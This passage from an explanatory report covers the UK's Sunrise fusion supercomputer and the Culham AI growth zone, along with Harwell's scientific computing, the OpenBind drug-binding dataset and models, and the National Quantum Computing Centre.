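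The third problem is fuel. The easiest fusion reaction uses two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and is very rare in nature. A power plant would have to breed its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it. Designers need to calculate whether enough neutrons would reach the lithium to replace the tritium the plant burns.

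AI can speed up this work. Researchers run a limited number of slow, detailed simulations and train a model on the results. The model can estimate how a new design will perform in a fraction of the time, and engineers run the full simulation only for the most promising designs. Rob Akers, UKAEA's director for computing programmes, expects some calculations to be hundreds of times faster than before. UKAEA also wants to build digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines that researchers keep up to date with experimental data. Engineers could try a change on the twin before risking it on the real machine.

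The government gives Sunrise's speed as up to 6.76 exaflops, or 6.76 billion billion calculations a second, of "AI-accelerated modelling". This figure is not comparable with those in the TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, which measures how fast they solve equations using 64-bit numbers, accurate to about 16 digits. AI models can use much shorter numbers, often of 16 or 8 bits, which chips process much faster. The fastest machine in the November 2025 TOP500 managed about 1.8 exaflops. Comparing the figures directly would make Sunrise nearly four times as fast, which is not credible for a 1.4 MW machine. The government did not state the precision behind its figure, so outsiders cannot convert it to a 64-bit equivalent. Sunrise will run much slower than 6.76 exaflops on simulations that need 64-bit precision.

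Sunrise would use 1.4% of the first 100 MW. The table shows how much electricity each stage of the zone would use if it ran at full power all year. The last column is based on the household consumption implied by Euronews' figures, about 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

| Stage | Power | Electricity per year | Equivalent in homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunrise | 1.4 MW | about 12 gigawatt-hours | about 4,900 |
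| First stage of the main data centre | 100 MW | 876 gigawatt-hours | about 350,000 |
| Full target | 500 MW | 4,380 gigawatt-hours | about 1.75 million |

So Sunrise is useful to fusion researchers, but it tells us very little about whether Culham can host a large commercial data centre.

### The link with Princeton

On 14 September 2026 UKAEA and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a US national laboratory, signed a declaration that they would "explore" linking Sunrise to STELLAR-AI, Princeton's computing platform for fusion. The headline of UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) is more definite than the declaration. STELLAR-AI is a $13 million platform, according to nuclear-news' *UK, USA enhance cooperation on fusion energy* (2026).

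The scientific case for the link is fairly strong. A model trained on data from one tokamak may fit the quirks of that machine, such as its walls or heating system, and fail on another. If researchers train it on data from two machines, patterns that hold in both are more likely to reflect the underlying physics. UKAEA's MAST Upgrade and Princeton's NSTX-U are similar enough for researchers to combine their data sensibly, because both are spherical tokamaks, a compact type shaped more like a cored apple than a doughnut.

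Two similar research machines are still a small sample, though, and good predictions for them would not prove that a model works for a power plant such as STEP, the prototype Britain hopes to have running in the 2040s. Akers said the laboratories would use simulation to fill gaps in the data and cover conditions that neither has explored. Predictions for those conditions would depend on the simulations being right.

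### Power, water, landscape and jobs

In a February 2025 press release, the UK government presented Culham as a place to research how fusion could power AI. But UKAEA does not expect fusion power before the 2040s, so a data centre built in the next few years would run on ordinary grid electricity. Akers said Sunrise would use wind and solar power. That is much easier to arrange for 1.4 MW than for 100 MW.

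Critics worry about the effect on the country's power supply. One witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that data centres were growing much faster than renewable energy, so they would lead to more fossil fuel generation. UKAEA has in effect replied that Culham has spare capacity, which addresses whether the cables can carry the power but not how it will be generated. Robert Ferry of the design consultancy BDP asked in The Stack whether the 100 MW on offer would be "anywhere near enough".

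Water use will depend on the cooling system. Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026) explains that evaporative cooling uses a lot of water that operators cannot easily reuse. Sunrise has direct liquid cooling, which Akers said would reduce its water use, but Oxford Clarion points out that such systems often rely on PFAS, a group of long-lasting toxic chemicals. UKAEA's market notice did not specify a cooling method for the main data centre, so nobody can yet estimate how much water it would need. Water is already contentious in the village. In September 2026, Culham Parish Council's *Next Meeting of the Parish Council* (2026) invited residents to discuss opposition to the proposed White Horse Reservoir, a separate project.

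UKAEA wrote in the notice that tall trees would make the data centre "invisible to the outside world". This is plausible for a 10-acre plot inside an existing research campus if the buildings are low enough, but a 500 MW development would probably need more land. The Campaign to Protect Rural England wants a national pause on building data centres until the rules are updated. According to Oxford Clarion, the plans for Culham, Bicester and Kidlington "have not met with universal local approval". But Culham has no planning application, so residents have no design to object to and South Oxfordshire District Council, which would normally decide on an application, has nothing to assess. The promise of extra business rates gives local councils a financial reason to welcome a data centre.

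The number of permanent jobs may be modest. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* links to a report of 800 jobs at a 500 MW development in Lanarkshire. At the same ratio, Culham's first 100 MW would bring about 160. The government hopes that other technology companies will follow. In The Spectator's *Starmer will need a miracle to boost his 'AI growth zones'* (2025), a columnist who visited the village was unconvinced.

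In October 2026 the government was considering making data centres invest in their local communities (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). UKAEA does not appear to have signed a contract with a developer, so it could still add this requirement to the terms.

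## Scientific computing, quantum machines and AI at Harwell

The government opened the Atomic Energy Research Establishment at Harwell in 1946, on a former RAF airfield, and its scientists built western Europe's first nuclear reactor there. British fusion research also began at Harwell, then moved to Culham in the 1960s. The site is now a general science campus with more than 250 organisations and 7,500 people, according to *New Harwell Quantum Cluster marks pivotal step for UK in quantum* by UKRI, the government's research funding body. A joint venture between UKAEA and the investment company Brookfield develops the campus alongside STFC, which is part of UKRI.

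Harwell needs so much computing partly because its instruments produce a lot of data. Diamond Light Source, a synchrotron, sends electrons round a ring at nearly the speed of light so that they give off very bright X-rays. The ISIS Neutron and Muon Source fires protons at a metal target to knock out neutrons, which reveal where the atoms in a material are and how they move. The Central Laser Facility runs very powerful lasers. Visiting scientists book time on these machines and often leave with more data than they can easily handle at their own institutions. *ALC overlap with IRIS* (Quinn and Jackson, 2024) lists new facilities and upgrades that would increase power, flux or brightness by 10 to 100 times, so the amount of data will probably keep growing.

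### Storage and processors

STFC Scientific Computing runs most of the shared computers, with staff at Harwell and at Daresbury in north-west England. Most of the data it stores comes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, according to UKRI's *Daresbury Laboratory*. Climate modelling is the second-largest source. In April 2026 a single collider experiment, ATLAS, had about 123.6 petabytes (123.6 million gigabytes) stored at STFC's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory at Harwell, according to GridPP's *ATLAS update* (2026). Three quarters of this was on tape, which is cheap but slow to read. The laboratory's disk store, Echo, was due to reach 145 usable petabytes around June, according to Byrne's *T1 storage* (2026).

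The Ada Lovelace Centre, a group of about 60 people within STFC Scientific Computing, writes software and develops AI methods for Diamond, ISIS and the lasers. It has no connection with the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which studies how AI affects society. Scientists can analyse their results remotely on the STFC Cloud, a pool of computers at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory. In March 2022 the cloud had 240 GPUs, which were about 97% busy (Dewhurst 2022, *STFC Cloud*). In April 2026 the laboratory was installing faster storage for AI work (Dewhurst 2026).

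Environmental scientists have their own machine, JASMIN. Many climate and satellite datasets are too big to send around, so researchers run their programs next to the data. Pamment and Pritchard (2026), in *Getting to know CEDA and JASMIN*, gave these figures for June 2026:

| | JASMIN |
|---|---|
| Users | 2,400, on more than 400 projects |
| Online storage | about 71 petabytes |
| Tape storage | about 90 petabytes |
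| Processor cores | more than 55,000, in 277 servers |
| GPUs | 20 |
| Power | about 350 kilowatts |

JASMIN uses about a quarter of the power planned for Sunrise, the fusion supercomputer at Culham. It is well suited to preparing data for a large AI model, but its 20 GPUs are too few to train one well.

The service also depends on a small team. On 18 November 2025 somebody moving data mistakenly removed just over 3 of the 27 petabytes in the online environmental archive. Colleagues acted quickly enough to save another 1.5 petabytes. They restored most of the loss from tape and fetched other files from partners, including 790 terabytes in 27 hours. By May 2026 everything was back except a few corrupt files and a couple of datasets whose tape backup had failed. *Data Recovery Incident* (2026), by CEDA, the centre that manages the archive, reports that only a few people understood the storage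 system in detail and that some of them were ill or away. Nobody had backed up the access permissions to tape, so users could not open some datasets that CEDA had announced as "fully restored".

### From a crystal to a dataset

OpenBind is the best example of an instrument at Harwell supplying data for AI research. The project, led by Diamond, measures how drug-like molecules bind to proteins. Most medicines work by attaching to a particular protein. AI systems such as AlphaFold learned from decades of public experimental data to predict the shapes of proteins, but there is much less data on proteins with drug molecules attached. The government gave OpenBind £8 million to help fill this gap, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026).

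The first dataset concerns the 2A protease of enterovirus A71, which causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The virus needs this enzyme to multiply. Researchers used the enzyme from a related virus as a stand-in because the two enzymes differ at only five positions, none near the active site.

In this kind of experiment, researchers grow crystals of the protein and soak them in solutions of very small molecules called fragments. They put each crystal in Diamond's X-ray beam, and the atoms scatter the X-rays into a pattern of spots. Software turns the pattern into a three-dimensional map, in which a bound fragment shows up as extra density. Chemists then make larger molecules based on the fragments that attached, and test them.

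The X-ray map shows where a molecule binds but not how strongly, so the researchers measured binding strength with a separate instrument. They reported it as K<sub>D</sub>, the concentration at which half the protein molecules have the compound attached. A lower K<sub>D</sub> means tighter binding. The dataset has 925 binding events from 699 compounds, with K<sub>D</sub> values for 601 of them, according to Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026).

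Researchers use machine learning mainly after these measurements. They train a model on some of the structures and check its predictions against others, and they hope it will eventually help them choose which compounds to make next. The OpenBind team trained its model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Diamond Light Source said in *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) that the project had produced 800 measurements in seven months, where such a dataset once took years. However, the structural work built on earlier research by another consortium, ASAP Discovery.

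### OpenBind's models

Announcements in May 2026 differed on which model was OpenBind v1. On 6 May Diamond used that name for the new model. Six days later the University of Oxford wrote that the model already released was specific to the 2A protease, and that v1, a general model, should follow at the end of the month. A general model came out in August under the name OpenBind-0.

OpenBind-0 does not yet show whether Diamond's new measurements improve general models. Its developers trained it on data up to June 2025 from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. Tamarind Bio, which offers access to the model, says on its page *Use OpenBind Online* that the training set contained no OpenBind data. The team instead used its own data to test the model, and released 717 further structures for that purpose.

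The results depended heavily on the protein. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that, for the 2A protease, at least one of OpenBind-0's top 25 predictions put the molecule in the right place in 92.2% of cases, and its top-ranked prediction was right in 73.8%. For FatA, a plant enzyme, the top-25 success rate was 28.2%, behind 39.4% for a rival model, Protenix. No model reached 10% on the enzymes that dengue and Zika viruses use to copy themselves. These enzymes are flexible and unlike most of the training data, and the models often placed the molecule in the wrong part of the protein.

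The developers also added a step that pushes the model towards chemically possible shapes as it generates an answer. On a separate benchmark, the step raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically valid from 48% to 61%.

The failures support OpenBind's argument that the field needs more data, since the models did worst on proteins unlike those they had seen. But when the team gave models extra training on fragment structures from the target protein itself, it helped with the 2A protease, helped slightly with FatA, and made hardly any difference for the dengue and Zika enzymes, so more measurements of the same protein may not be enough. OpenBind plans to cover many more proteins, which will test its approach better.

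### AI at the instruments

Most of the other AI work at Harwell aims to get more out of the instruments. STFC Scientific Computing's *AI for Science* lists dozens of projects. One monitors certain neutron experiments at ISIS as they run, so scientists can stop once they have enough data and free the beam for someone else. Others help operators tune the ISIS accelerator, predict laser damage in real time and focus microscopes automatically. Another manages data from MAST, a fusion machine at Culham.

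The Ada Lovelace Centre and Diamond are working on a more ambitious project, Autonomous Laboratories, in which AI makes some of the decisions during an experiment. It has almost £125,000 in funding, according to STFC Scientific Computing. That might pay for one or two researchers for a year, so the project is best seen as a pilot.

Harwell appears to have no AI safety research programme. STFC's themes are data analysis, benchmarks, image processing, automated facilities and core AI research, and the core research projects mostly concern mathematics and new learning methods. The benchmarks test how well models perform on scientific tasks and how efficiently they run on different computers, but not whether they have the kind of dangerous capabilities that worried the scientists at Ditchley. One of the campus's 250 organisations could be doing safety work without publicising it.

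### Where the big AI computers are

STFC's Hartree Centre is at Daresbury, near Liverpool, though people sometimes place it at Harwell because STFC has laboratories at both sites. Its new AI supercomputer, Mary Coombs, is also at Daresbury and can do 24.41 million billion calculations a second. The centre works mainly with businesses and public bodies (Hartree Centre, *STFC launches powerful new AI supercomputer for industry*).

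Harwell also has neither of the first two machines in the AI Research Resource, the national set of supercomputers for AI. Isambard-AI is in Bristol and Dawn is in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation of the two machines that the government published in November 2026. The consultants who wrote the evaluation called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects from 43 universities. Isambard-AI ranked 15th in the world in November 2026 and Dawn 117th, down from 11th and 92nd a year earlier. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, compared with JASMIN's 20.

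This arrangement makes sense as long as researchers at Harwell can get time on the Bristol machine, as OpenBind did. Getting time may become harder. The consultants found that there was enough capacity during the period they studied, but that demand was already starting to reach the limit as start-ups received more of the time. A second government-commissioned report predicted that British demand for AI computing would grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031.

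STFC is also short of money, and told researchers early in 2026 that it had to make large savings. It is unclear how much of the savings will come from computing at Harwell. JASMIN's funding comes mainly from a different research council, but its managers were still making the case for replacing its GPUs in spring 2026.

### The National Quantum Computing Centre

The National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC), a national laboratory at Harwell, gave researchers access to quantum computers before its own building opened. According to Harwell Campus' *Harwell’s National Quantum Computing Centre signs agreement with IBM*, an agreement that followed the National Quantum Strategy of March 2023 let them use IBM's machines over the internet, including processors with more than 100 qubits. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, the 0 or 1 that an ordinary computer stores.

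The National Quantum Computing Centre's 4,000-square-metre building opened in October 2024. Its 12 quantum computers were still in development, although Computer Weekly's *National quantum computer centre to open at Harwell* described the facility as "equipped with" them. Companies led the work on eight of the machines and the centre's scientists led the work on four, according to Harwell Campus' *UK National Quantum Computing Centre opens at Harwell*. The machines were prototypes of competing designs, including some that used trapped ions, superconducting circuits or very cold atoms as qubits. In 2025 UKRI still wrote that the building "will house" 12 machines, and there appears to be no public count of how many now work.

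Anyone with a valid use for the machines can apply to use them, but they are not suitable for training today's AI models. A qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1, and describing 100 linked qubits fully can take 2<sup>100</sup> numbers. But measuring them gives just 100 ordinary bits, and the rest of the information is lost. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, so that a right one is likely to appear. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers.

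Training a language model is a very different job, in which the computer works through trillions of words and makes small adjustments to billions of numbers, mostly by multiplying large tables of figures. GPUs are good at this because they do thousands of multiplications at once. A quantum computer would have to load all that text through slow, error-prone operations, then repeat the calculation a huge number of times to read out the results. Researchers are studying quantum machine learning, and the centre's promoters mention uses in medical diagnosis and fraud detection, but these are future possibilities.

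The centre started with £93 million of public money and later received another £50 million. In June 2025 it became the first British institution to get a ten-year funding commitment, within a £670 million package for quantum computing. Julia Sutcliffe, the chief scientific adviser at the Department for Business and Trade, later said in a speech quoted by UKRI that the £670 million was to support the British quantum computing sector. The centre's share does not appear to be public, and UKRI's *Ten-year backing for NQCC gives certainty to quantum computing* gives no figure for it.

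In November 2025 STFC and its partners launched the Harwell Quantum Cluster, with the centre as its main facility. Over ten years they want to grow more than 100 quantum companies, create over 1,000 skilled jobs and attract more than £1 billion of investment. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, described the £1 billion as private investment, but UKRI listed it as "public and private", so government grants could meet part of the target. Harwell had attracted over £250 million of private investment by the launch. The partners also signed a memorandum of understanding with Quantum Exponential Group, an investment company, but UKRI did not mention any sum the company had promised to invest.
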